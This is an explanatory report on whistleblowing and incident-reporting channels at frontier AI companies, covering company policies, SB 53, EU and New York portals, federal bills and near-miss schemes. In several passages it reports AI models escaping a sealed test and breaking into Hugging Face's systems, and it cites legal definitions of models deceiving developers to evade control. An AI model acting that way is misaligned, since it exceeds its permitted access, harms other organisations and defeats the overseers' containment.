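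In the November edition, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI again said that it had a policy but did not publish it. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, declined to answer the whistleblowing questions. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) also covers what companies have made public. In its code of ethics, for instance, Alibaba tells employees to report violations to a compliance officer and promises no retaliation, but refers to separate rules for details.

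AIWI grades companies' openness about their reporting channels on three levels. A company reaches Level 0 by disclosing that it has a policy, Level 1 by publishing the policy, and Level 2 by publishing evidence of how well the channel works, such as the number of reports and what happened to the people who made them. AIWI's campaign page, *AI Companies*, compares OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and the French developer Mistral. All six reach Level 0, and none reaches Level 2.

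The raters differ over Anthropic mainly because they assessed it at different times. The Future of Life Institute correctly recorded its policy as private in November 2025. AIWI raised Anthropic's grade in December after the company published part of the policy, but a copy of AIWI's campaign table still shows Anthropic failing Level 1. Either a pass or a fail would be reasonable, since Anthropic had published the rules for one kind of report and kept the rest private.

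OpenAI's Level 1 pass is harder to explain. AIWI lists what a Level 1 policy might contain, including individually enforceable rights, a way to appeal, and guarantees that the people handling reports are independent. In its January 2026 assessment, AIWI found that OpenAI's policy had no appeal process, left the Compliance team's independence ambiguous, and did not make the promise against retaliation binding beyond what the law already requires. AIWI presents its list as examples, so a pass seems to mean little more than that anyone can read the policy. AIWI warns that the table does not measure quality, but a reader who sees a "Yes" next to OpenAI could easily miss that warning.

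The January assessment does deal with quality. AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on its 2024 policy and judged that the new policy at least partly met eight, including three of the five it considered critical. It welcomed the larger role for Compliance because it thought the earlier arrangement left too much to company lawyers, whose job is to protect the company. It also praised the new deadlines for replies but didn't mention that OpenAI specifies them only for misconduct. Some of the remaining gaps involve California legal requirements, such as monthly updates to the reporter, though OpenAI may meet these without saying so in the policy.

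OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when the recommendations arrived, so the score doesn't show how much AIWI influenced the policy. The two raters are also not fully independent. AIWI used the Future of Life Institute's data to check companies' claims, and both organisations want companies to disclose more. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations.

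AIWI also thinks that companies that keep their policies private are unlikely to have better systems than OpenAI. This is plausible, since a company with strong protections has reason to advertise them. But a private policy could still be good, and OpenAI published its own only after the controversy over its exit agreements.

### Whether employees use the channels

No frontier company regularly publishes how many reports it receives or what it does with them. Anthropic came closest during a review of its Responsible Scaling Policy, when it informally gave METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, some information about how its channel was used. Such figures are fairly common elsewhere. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 companies in the Netherlands, 54% of which published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

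No figures are available, so the evidence comes from employees who have spoken to AIWI. A large share of the current and former insiders it interviewed did not know about their company's reporting system or did not understand it. One respondent to its anonymous survey felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another thought that using them was unlikely to lead to dismissal but expected "subtle, indirect consequences". A former insider claimed that managers automatically learned which employees had taken whistleblowing training. If this is accurate, employees could draw attention to themselves by learning how to report anonymously.

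AIWI does not say on its campaign page how many people it interviewed or how it chose them. People with bad experiences may be more willing than others to talk to an organisation that supports whistleblowers. However, the answers resemble what Boeing's staff told the expert panel and what Milliken and colleagues heard in their interviews.

AIWI advises employees to see an independent lawyer before they report anything serious, even internally. It points out that about 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, involved people who had first reported inside their company. That share is high partly because most people report internally first. About 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers in 2021 had done so. The two percentages describe different groups, but if they described the same one, retaliation would be about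 six times as common among people who reported internally as among those who went straight to the SEC. People whose employers never learn of their reports are also unlikely to suffer retaliation for them. The comparison gives some support to AIWI's caution about internal channels, but it doesn't provide an estimate of the danger at an AI company.

AIWI runs a service called Third Opinion, which lets insiders anonymously ask independent technical experts questions without revealing confidential information. This could help someone who doubts her own judgement, because she usually has to resolve that doubt herself before filing a report. An expert might tell her that her worry is reasonable or that she has misunderstood something. But if her doubt depends on an unpublished test result, she may not be able to explain it without revealing that result.

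### A letter that executives signed

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of nearly a dozen technology companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It came about a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. According to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, the non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI supported the initiative. KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'* later put the number of signatories at nearly 1,400.

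The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They worried that AI systems that help build their successors could improve faster than people can understand or control them. The statement did not demand an immediate pause.

This does not show that the fear visible in 2024 had gone, because signing the two letters carried different risks. The 2024 signatories accused AI companies of having strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, whereas those in 2026 asked the government for help, and some of their bosses signed too. Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the chief scientist of Meta's superintelligence laboratory. Anthropic publicly welcomed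 the statement. An Anthropic researcher took little risk by signing a document that her chief executive had signed, and at some companies a refusal might have been harder to explain.

The letter may still have helped counter pluralistic ignorance. An engineer could see that more than a thousand people in her industry, including some of its most senior scientists, shared a concern she might have hesitated to mention.

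### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and explained why on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported the next day that his post had more than 115 million views.

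*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon considered the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. Researchers saw the hazards but continued because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Coxon did not think private companies should make this decision alone.

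An internal channel could have done little with such a warning. Coxon told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He therefore had no breach to report through Anthropic's anonymous channel. Under OpenAI's broader rules he could have filed a safety concern, but the reviewers might well have decided that the right executives had already considered it. The chief executives of both companies also knew the argument. Altman had warned in 2023 that AI could cause grievous harm to the world, and Amodei had called for regulation to control the risks.

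Coxon's name made his warning more credible than an unsigned post would have been. He had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and he told Mills that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his equity there would have vested, so he no longer stood to gain from a rise in its value, though he still held equity in OpenAI. Few people can give up that much, and an anonymous author who had done so couldn't easily prove it.

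Coxon was also fairly junior, and KSL reported that his post gained attention after a more senior colleague supported it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems act as people intend) at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, but considered the risk from present models low. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) also quotes Samuel Marks, another research leader there, who wrote in a personal capacity that many staff at AI developers "desperately want to slow down". Hubinger and Marks could support Coxon because they could see what he had written.

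### What colleagues already knew

The reaction inside Anthropic is a rough test of why other people had not said this in public before. If pluralistic ignorance had kept them quiet, Coxon's post should have surprised them, because each would have thought the others were calm. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes the opposite. "It's what we've all been saying," one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, and another wrote that Coxon had in effect "taken the group chat public." Staff at several companies had been discussing their worries in encrypted chats and at private dinners, and some joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed.

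These people evidently knew they were not alone in worrying. But the article draws on about a dozen employees, and those who join group chats about AI safety are likely to be more worried than most. Coxon thought that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake. An engineer there who worried but belonged to none of the chats might have concluded that she was the only one. A company could find out whether it has such employees by anonymously surveying all its staff, including the people journalists and campaigners seldom meet.

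People outside the companies knew less about what insiders thought. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers chose their words in the press to sound sensible, while he heard the same people express fear in private. The public could therefore mistake their restraint for confidence, even though some executives had warned of catastrophe for years. To that extent, pluralistic ignorance may describe the public better than the staff.

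Fear explains more of the employees' silence, although they seem to have feared more than one thing. Connor Leahy, US director of ControlAI, which lobbies for AI regulation, told the newspaper that people had been very scared of seeming too alarmist or extreme. He was speaking about other people, and his organisation wants them to speak out, but his account fits the order of events. After Coxon posted, Hubinger and Marks supported him under their own names, as did employees elsewhere. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called for AI companies to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone. Grace's account of how concern builds predicts something like this.

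Other explanations also fit this order of events. The Hugging Face attack had alarmed many of these people in July, and they might have spoken out soon anyway. Diffusion of responsibility may also have played a part, because somebody in a chat full of worried colleagues can easily assume that someone else will go public. Some may have kept quiet because they thought speaking would change nothing while companies were competing.

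Fear of punishment had probably eased since 2024, when every current OpenAI employee who signed the letter withheld their name, but it had not disappeared. Most of the employees who described the private conversations to the newspaper were not named, and an OpenAI employee who passed internal messages to a journalist could be breaking the company's rules. The public support for Coxon also does not show that speaking out was safe, because subtler punishment would not be visible within a week.

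Some employees have since tried to organise. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff wants to help workers act together to hold companies to their safety commitments. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee who announced the coalition, urged employees who stay to think about how to use their leverage. A group like this could make a worried employee less isolated without requiring her to resign, though members would still have to decide whether to reveal their names to their employers.

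Managers responded in the week of Coxon's resignation. Altman told staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Amodei published an essay arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly expressed support. But both OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to sell shares to the public within the next year, Chinese competitors were close behind, and the companies feared that agreeing to slow down together could break competition law.

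## Laws and government portals for warnings about AI

A company can change its own reporting policy at any time, and an employee who relied on the old version may be unable to enforce it. Since late 2025, governments have added rules and reporting channels that companies cannot change. California requires the largest AI developers to let some employees report catastrophic dangers anonymously. The European Union runs an anonymous reporting tool, and New York's Attorney General has asked AI workers to write to her office. These measures mostly suit reports of broken rules, but many of the dangers that worry AI researchers don't yet involve breaking any rule.

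### What California requires

California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, effective January 2026. The law defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a large frontier developer as one that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). In *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) counted only OpenAI as a publicly known large frontier developer in late January 2026. Anthropic had already published a framework partly to comply with the law, so outsiders' estimates of computing power may not be enough to determine which companies the law covers.

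Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Three of the four kinds of incident count only if harm has already happened. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely and outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

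A company that discovers a danger before anyone is hurt therefore rarely has to report it. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, object that this leaves early warnings to employees, who risk their jobs by giving them. Koch founded AIWI and wants stronger protection for whistleblowers, but the text of the law supports their objection.

SB 53 requires large developers to give "covered employees" an anonymous channel for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law's safety and transparency rules. The developer must update the reporter every month on its investigation and what it has done in response. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except those whom a report accuses.

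Monthly updates should help people who expect nobody to read their reports. They also go further than OpenAI's published policy, which sets no timetable for safety concerns. The quarterly rule makes it harder for a manager to suppress a warning, because the directors must eventually see it.

SB 53 also addresses two obstacles that anonymity cannot remove. It bars frontier developers from using contracts to stop covered employees from making the disclosures it protects, and it requires developers to tell these employees about their rights, through workplace notices or in writing once a year. AIWI found that many insiders were unaware or unsure of their company's reporting system, so even a yearly written notice could help.

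### Which employees and which dangers

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This could be read to mean only part of the safety team, or to include anyone who works on information security, because the theft of a model can be such an incident. LawAI thinks the wording is broad enough that it probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but a court may have to decide.

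The danger must also be large. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve at least one of the following:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
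- a model evading the control of its developer or user

This list excludes cyberattacks that a person directs a model to carry out, however much damage they do. Hundreds of deaths might not count either if they happened at different times and from different causes, because they would not come from a single incident.

LawAI worries that the threshold will discourage reports, and suggests that a risk of 49 deaths would not meet it. The law is slightly broader than that, because it also counts serious injuries. But nobody can predict the casualties of a new kind of accident so precisely, and an employee who has to guess whether a danger is big enough may say nothing.

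### Good faith and reasonable cause

A covered employee must believe in good faith that her company is creating a catastrophic danger or breaking the rules to use the anonymous channel, but she needs "reasonable cause" for that belief to claim protection from retaliation. LawAI points out that an employee could therefore use the channel as the law intends and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and punished her.

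This gap matters mainly if companies can identify reporters. LawAI expects that they often could, especially if they opened the channel only to covered employees, because few people could then have written a given report. The law does not explicitly forbid companies from trying to identify reporters.

The stricter standard has some justification, because without it a company might be unable to discipline someone who sincerely but carelessly accused colleagues repeatedly. Reasonable cause does not require proof, and LawAI considers the standard favourable to whistleblowers. Still, applying it to internal reports seems a mistake. Early warnings often start as poorly supported worries, and listening to one takes a company little effort. The standard also reinforces the belief, which Detert and Edmondson studied, that employees need solid data before they speak.

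An employee who meets the standard must first show in court that her report probably contributed to her punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can block the punishment during the case and make the company pay her legal fees if she wins. These rules might help engineers like those at Boeing who said managers gave them unwanted assignments after they raised concerns.

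A dispute at OpenAI shows why the burden of proof matters. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. An outsider cannot tell who is right. Concerns about child safety would not normally meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk, so it would probably protect her only if she had also reported a breach of the law.

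The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation and up to $1 million for each other breach of SB 53. A company with revenue of $500 million a year takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes. A lawsuit could cost the company much more, but the employee would have to bring it.

### An engineer who distrusts a test

Suppose an engineer at a large frontier developer learns that the company will test a new model's hacking skills next week in a sealed computer environment. She suspects the environment will not contain the model but cannot prove it. Her worry is realistic, since OpenAI's models escaped from such a test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

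If her job includes securing these tests, she is probably a covered employee. The law lists a model evading its developer's control, but she must also honestly believe that an escape could injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. If she expects the model only to copy some files from another company, her concern does not qualify as a catastrophic danger.

If she fears something worse and reports it anonymously, SB 53 requires the company to send her monthly updates but not to postpone the test. Her first update could arrive three weeks after the test, and the directors might hear of her warning even later. The NASA engineers who worried about Columbia also needed an answer within days, which SB 53 would not have guaranteed.

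Whether the law protects her depends on the reasons for her suspicion. A vague feeling about the model would probably not amount to reasonable cause. She would have a much stronger claim if she knew that an earlier model had escaped from the same environment, or that nobody had fixed a known flaw, even if the new model did not escape.

She may be able to report a breach of the law without estimating how many people might be hurt. A large developer's framework must describe how the company manages the risk of a model getting around oversight during internal use. If the framework promises an inspection before every test and the company skips one, the company has broken the law. California's older whistleblower law protects any employee who reports such a breach with reasonable cause, including those SB 53 does not count as covered. But companies write their own frameworks, so employees have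 fewer breaches to report if their company promises fewer inspections.

She can also report her concern directly to the state's Attorney General or a federal authority, where she is again protected only if she has reasonable cause. Her report would be exempt from California's public records law, but LawAI notes that SB 53 does not require these outside channels to offer anonymity or confidentiality. The Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has not broken a law. Going to a journalist would be riskier, because SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even in an emergency.

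If the engineer is a contractor, she loses nearly all of this. The company does not have to offer her the anonymous channel, and neither SB 53 nor the older law protects contractors. If she has worked full time for one company for years, she might persuade a court that she is an employee, but she could not know whether the court would agree before she reported. OpenAI's policy accepts reports from contractors, so there she would have to rely on the company's promise.

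| The engineer's position | Anonymous internal channel under SB 53 | Legal protection in California |
|---|---|---|
| Covered employee with an honest suspicion but no reasonable cause | Open | None under SB 53 |
| Covered employee with reasonable cause to fear a catastrophe | Open | Yes, inside the company or with the authorities |
| Other employee with reasonable cause to suspect a breach of the framework | Uncertain | Yes, under the older law |
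| Other employee who fears a catastrophe but knows of no breach | The company need not offer it | None under either law |
| Contractor | The company need not offer it | None, unless a court treats her as an employee |

Members of the public, including contractors, can report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. The office must review reports from companies but can choose whether to review those from the public. Most critical safety incidents involve harm that has already happened.

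Outside organisations that test models for AI companies have the same problem. According to Ganz and Koch, legislators removed protections for them from SB 53 at the last minute. A non-disclosure agreement can therefore stop a tester from telling a regulator about a danger the company has chosen to ignore. Testers are often well placed to notice such dangers and have less interest than the developer in releasing the model.

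### The European tool and Article 87

The contractor would have more options in Europe. At the end of November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous tool for reporting breaches of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among the eligible users, who must have a professional connection to a company that provides a general-purpose AI model or certain other AI systems.

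The European Commission's page for its *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a secure inbox where people can submit documents, track their reports and answer questions anonymously. An official could therefore ask the engineer which part of the test environment she distrusted.

The European Commission lets some people complain anonymously, but businesses that build products on other companies' models have a separate channel. The Commission's *Complaints channel downstream providers using general purpose AI models* requires them to identify themselves. A business in a dispute with its supplier usually has less to fear from giving its name than an employee does, and the Commission may need to know which product is affected.

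When the tool opened, it could hide reporters' names but did not automatically protect them from retaliation. Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, applies the European Union's 2019 whistleblowing directive to breaches of the Act, and this protection was due to begin on 2 August 2026. According to the guide on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the directive covers contractors and suppliers as well as employees, but some countries might be late in writing it into national law. Engineers in some member states may therefore still lack protection.

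The directive also protects reporters' relatives, but SB 53 does not. LawAI thinks this omission matters in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI. An employee there may fear for her husband's job as well as her own.

The European system still depends on a legal breach. If the engineer's company has met every duty in the AI Act, the AI Office has little to enforce when she reports her suspicion. American employees can also send reports to Brussels if they meet the tool's conditions, and Ganz and Koch suggest that some may do so if American officials lack the expertise to understand the reports. But an employee in California could not count on European law to protect her job.

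### New York's invitation

In September 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James issued an alert urging AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through her office's whistleblower portal. *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) reports that anyone with inside knowledge can complain anonymously and that the alert did not name a company or investigation.

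The portal is probably older. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push* describes it as opened for this purpose, but Maimin and McGee (2019), in *New York Attorney General's Office Launches First-in-Nation Whistleblower Portal*, reported the launch of what appears to be the same system seven years earlier. Cadwalader's *NY AG Launches Online Whistleblower Portal* explains that anonymous users had to download Tor, a web browser that hides where a connection comes from. An employee who did this on a work laptop might attract her employer's attention.

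If the portal already existed, the Attorney General's alert mainly added an invitation for AI researchers to use it. The invitation could still make a difference, because a researcher might otherwise not think to report a dangerous model through a general complaints portal, or might expect the officials who run it to take no interest.

New York also had limited powers over AI safety in 2026. The alert cited laws on data security and computer hacking, which could apply if a model broke into another company's systems. From 1 January 2027, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) will require large AI developers to disclose their safety measures and report incidents promptly. A warning about undisclosed safety measures will then be easier to act on.

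New York's attorney general announced a unit on 17 November that will enforce the RAISE Act and give technical advice to the rest of the office, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reports that the unit was still recruiting lawyers later that month.

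California's Attorney General has announced plans to hire an AI expert. Such expertise matters because employees seem to doubt that officials would understand them. In a survey of staff at frontier companies by AIWI, a whistleblowing charity, every respondent was "Not Confident At All" or "Not Very Confident" that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Ganz and Koch, who report this result, do not say how many people answered, and people who respond to such a charity may be unusually distrustful. Still, the result matches the sense of futility that researchers have found among employees elsewhere.

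New York's general whistleblower law may help the engineer more than the portal would. According to LawAI, it covers contractors and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no company has broken a law. Significant harm to one person can be enough, so if New York law applied to her work, she would not have to predict 50 casualties, though she would still need a reasonable basis for her concern.

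### Bills in Congress

In May 2025, US Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would provide similar protection nationwide. It would cover people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, or a breach of federal law.

The bill had not passed by late 2026. In September, Grassley tried to pass it in the Senate by unanimous consent, which any senator can block by objecting. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described it as still pending in early November. In June, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported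 that legislators were still negotiating additions to the defence bill at the start of December. If neither proposal passes before this Congress ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the protections in the next one, where Democrats will control both chambers.

It is unclear whether Grassley's original bill covers contractors. According to Legal 500, it does, but Sayidali and colleagues describe their inclusion as an improvement in the defence-bill version. The answer could determine whether the contractor in the example has any federal protection.

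*June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes a rival draft, the Great American AI Act, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would require the largest developers to undergo audits twice a year and report critical incidents to federal regulators. It has its own whistleblower protections, but for three years it would also block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. If this overrode SB 53's safety rules, California employees could no longer report a company for breaking them. Late in the year, Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act, another bill she wrote with Obernolte. Her new version would override only state laws that are less strict, so it would threaten California's channel less.

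The central phrase in Grassley's proposal is "substantial and specific". SB 53 uses almost the same words but also requires a catastrophic risk. Under the federal bill, the engineer could point to a particular flaw in a test without showing that an escape might injure more than 50 people. Sayidali and colleagues note that this standard has protected federal employees for decades, and that courts have not made them wait for a catastrophe.

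A company might object that the standard is too vague for AI, where experts disagree about what is dangerous. Someone as worried about extinction as Evan Hubinger of Anthropic could regard work on almost any advanced model as a substantial danger. Companies may also fear that employees will disclose trade secrets to officials whenever they lose an argument about a release. The word "specific" limits this risk. A report about an unrepaired flaw in a test environment would probably be specific enough, while Jacob Coxon's warning that competition would push companies to cut corners would probably be too general.

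Employees have the opposite objection, that the word "specific" may exclude the earliest warnings. Someone who sees a model behave strangely may not yet know what could go wrong. The federal proposals also require a reasonable belief, so someone with only a hunch could not count on being protected. The proposals would still be a clear improvement for anyone who can describe a danger but cannot name a broken law or estimate the number of victims.

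### The first official figures

Little is known publicly about how many people have used these channels. From 1 January 2027, California's Attorney General must send the state's legislature and governor a yearly summary, without names, of the covered employees' reports that the office has reviewed. The Office of Emergency Services must do the same for critical safety incidents.

The Attorney General's figures will leave out reports that employees make only inside their companies, because SB 53 requires companies to show these to directors but not to publish a count. They will also leave out contractors and employees whom the law does not cover. A low number could mean that internal channels work well, that few people qualify, or that people are still afraid to report. The Attorney General must also omit anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality, so if only a few people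 at a few companies have reported, the summary may have to be too vague to show what worried them.

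## Shared near-miss reporting for drones, biology laboratories and AI

Since 2021, drone operators have been able to report mistakes to NASA through the same system as pilots, with the same protection. Their experience is the closest thing to a test of whether aviation's reporting system works for a newer technology. Biology laboratories and AI companies lack several of the conditions that made it work for pilots. A similar system would still have been useful to AI companies in 2026, when their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests.

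### Drone operators and NASA

sUAS News' *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System ASRS for UAS now online* (2021) describes how a group from the Unmanned Aviation Safety Team lobbied NASA for a reporting form that suited drones (UAS stands for unmanned aircraft system). Hobbyists, companies and public agencies can all use it. According to NASA's *UAS Safety*, the FAA's waiver covers them too.

In *ASRS for Unmanned Aviation Systems*, Becky Hooey, director of NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, counts 692 reports involving drones between April 2021 and June 2024, or about 18 a month. Drone operators and their crews wrote 340 of these, and pilots of ordinary aircraft wrote 300. In 2023, drones were the subject of 208 of the 106,087 reports NASA received, or about one in 500. More than 415,000 people in the United States held remote pilot certificates by October 2024, so most drone errors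 probably go unreported.

The operators' reports are much like pilots' reports. Of the 259 who chose a category, 102 said the drone had strayed into or out of a particular airspace. One operator had flown above the 400-foot limit because his drone displayed its height in metres. Another flew after an app showed no temporary flight restrictions, then found one in a second app. Both had reason to keep quiet about breaking a rule, and a clearer display or a better app could have prevented their errors. Researchers have also begun to use the reports. *An Examination of UAS Incidents* (Sun and Hubbard, 2025), for example, uses those about drones flown by certificated remote pilots.

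The clearest result so far concerns crop-spraying. Several agricultural pilots reported near collisions with drones that were spraying neighbouring fields. One pilot struck the ground with a wingtip while dodging a drone and trying to fly under power lines, but kept flying. NASA issued an alert. Hooey lists webinars, trade associations and universities as ways to reach farmers who fly drones, but does not mention any change in the rules.

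All three reports quoted in the alert came from pilots of crewed aircraft, a profession that had used the system for decades. In one case, the drone's operator did not seem to be watching it, so he probably did not notice the near miss and could not have reported it. Similarly, the helicopter operators near Washington could not report setting off alarms in airliners because they did not know they had done so.

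Commercial operators wrote 51% of the drone operators' reports that NASA had fully processed, and recreational flyers wrote 25%, although about half of registered drones are recreational. Perhaps the FAA's waiver is worth more to people who fly for a living. They may also fly more, or be more likely to have heard of NASA's system. Its newsletter for drone operators had only about 1,100 subscribers in 2024. NASA could offer drone operators the form, the analysts and the waiver, but they lacked the long habit of reporting that pilots had built up.

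### Biology laboratories

For *Practicing Just Culture in Biomedical Laboratories* (2025), Vijayan interviewed fifteen biomedical laboratory workers and five aviation workers. The laboratory workers were extremely reluctant to report incidents, even though a pricked finger or a torn glove is a definite event and should be easy to report. The law requires commercial aviation to have a "just culture", in which people can report errors without fear of blame but remain accountable for their conduct. Vijayan found that laboratories' systems for managing biological risks lack one. The study is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and fifteen interviews are too few to show how widespread the reluctance is.

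A shared scheme modelled on NASA's would have difficulty making reporting safe for these workers. The FAA can promise not to suspend a pilot's certificate, but a young researcher is more likely to worry about the head of her laboratory, who writes her references and decides which projects she joins. An outside body could keep her name secret, but it couldn't protect her if he guessed that she had made the report.

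If only a few laboratories work with a particular virus, a reader might easily guess which one a report came from, even with the laboratory's name deleted. Deleting the name of the virus would help, but other laboratories might then not know whether the warning applied to them.

It would also be hard to tell how much such a scheme missed. Investigators can look for unreported incidents in hospital patient records or airport radar data, but a torn glove in a laboratory leaves no record unless somebody writes it down or falls ill.

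### Incident databases and mandatory reports

The World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* (2022) suggested a confidential database where AI professionals could raise ethical concerns, and a separate one for users. The main public databases of AI incidents contain only what somebody has made public or volunteered, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025). Two of the best known, the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), draw incidents from news articles.

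The AI Incident Database accepts cases of "near harm" as well as harm. But a journalist is unlikely to hear that an AI agent tried to leave a sealed test and failed, so a database built from news will contain few such cases.

Mandatory reports can contain more detail. A draft of the European Union's code of practice asked companies to reconstruct the chain of events behind a serious incident and analyse its root cause. The AI Act sets reporting deadlines of two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act's definition of a serious incident covers harm that has happened and leaves out near misses. California's SB 53 covers only a narrow category of near misses, in which a model deceives its developers.

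Many other countries have weaker rules or none. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) looked for rules on reporting serious incidents. It recorded 27 provisions that required or recommended reporting and confirmed 78 cases where there was no such provision. Most of the 27 named a body to report to but did not fully define what to report or by when. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

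Sidhu and colleagues conclude that AI has no widely adopted system for tracking near misses. Automatic monitoring cannot fully replace one. In a study they cite of generative AI cloud services, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. They also propose a standard report in which the author marks each answer as known, estimated or unknown and can add more information later. This could help engineers who believe they need solid data before they speak, because they would see from the form that estimates are acceptable.

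### Who should receive the reports

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, requested by the state's governor, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommend a government-run reporting system. Developers would have to report certain harms, and users could report voluntarily. The government could keep reports confidential and share anonymised findings with other companies. Because even mandatory systems can miss many cases, as with reactions to vaccines, they suggest that legal safe harbours or other incentives may be needed to encourage reporting.

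They cite NASA's system as an example of confidential reporting, but also want reports to reach agencies with authority over the relevant field. Those agencies could act on a report quickly, but this would recreate the problem the FAA had with its own programme in 1975. A legal duty to report eases the problem somewhat for companies, but a company that fears a fine can still interpret the duty narrowly.

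Bommasani and colleagues would also begin with a short list of harms, because broad criteria elsewhere have made useful reports hard to find among the rest. Carl Macrae made a similar complaint about hospitals. A short list might leave out near misses at first, although they give the earliest warning. Others cited by Sidhu and colleagues want companies to report every incident and near miss, which would require far more people to read the reports.

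Chatzipanagiotis's proposal for the EU AI Act, summarised in *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), is closer to the arrangement with NASA. It would separate incident reporting from liability and use independent investigators. But liability includes compensation for victims as well as fines. A government can waive its own fines, as the FAA does. If it also waived victims' right to sue, an organisation whose systems were damaged by an AI model would have to bear the loss so that others could learn from the incident. It might be fairer to keep the report itself out of court but let victims gather their own evidence.

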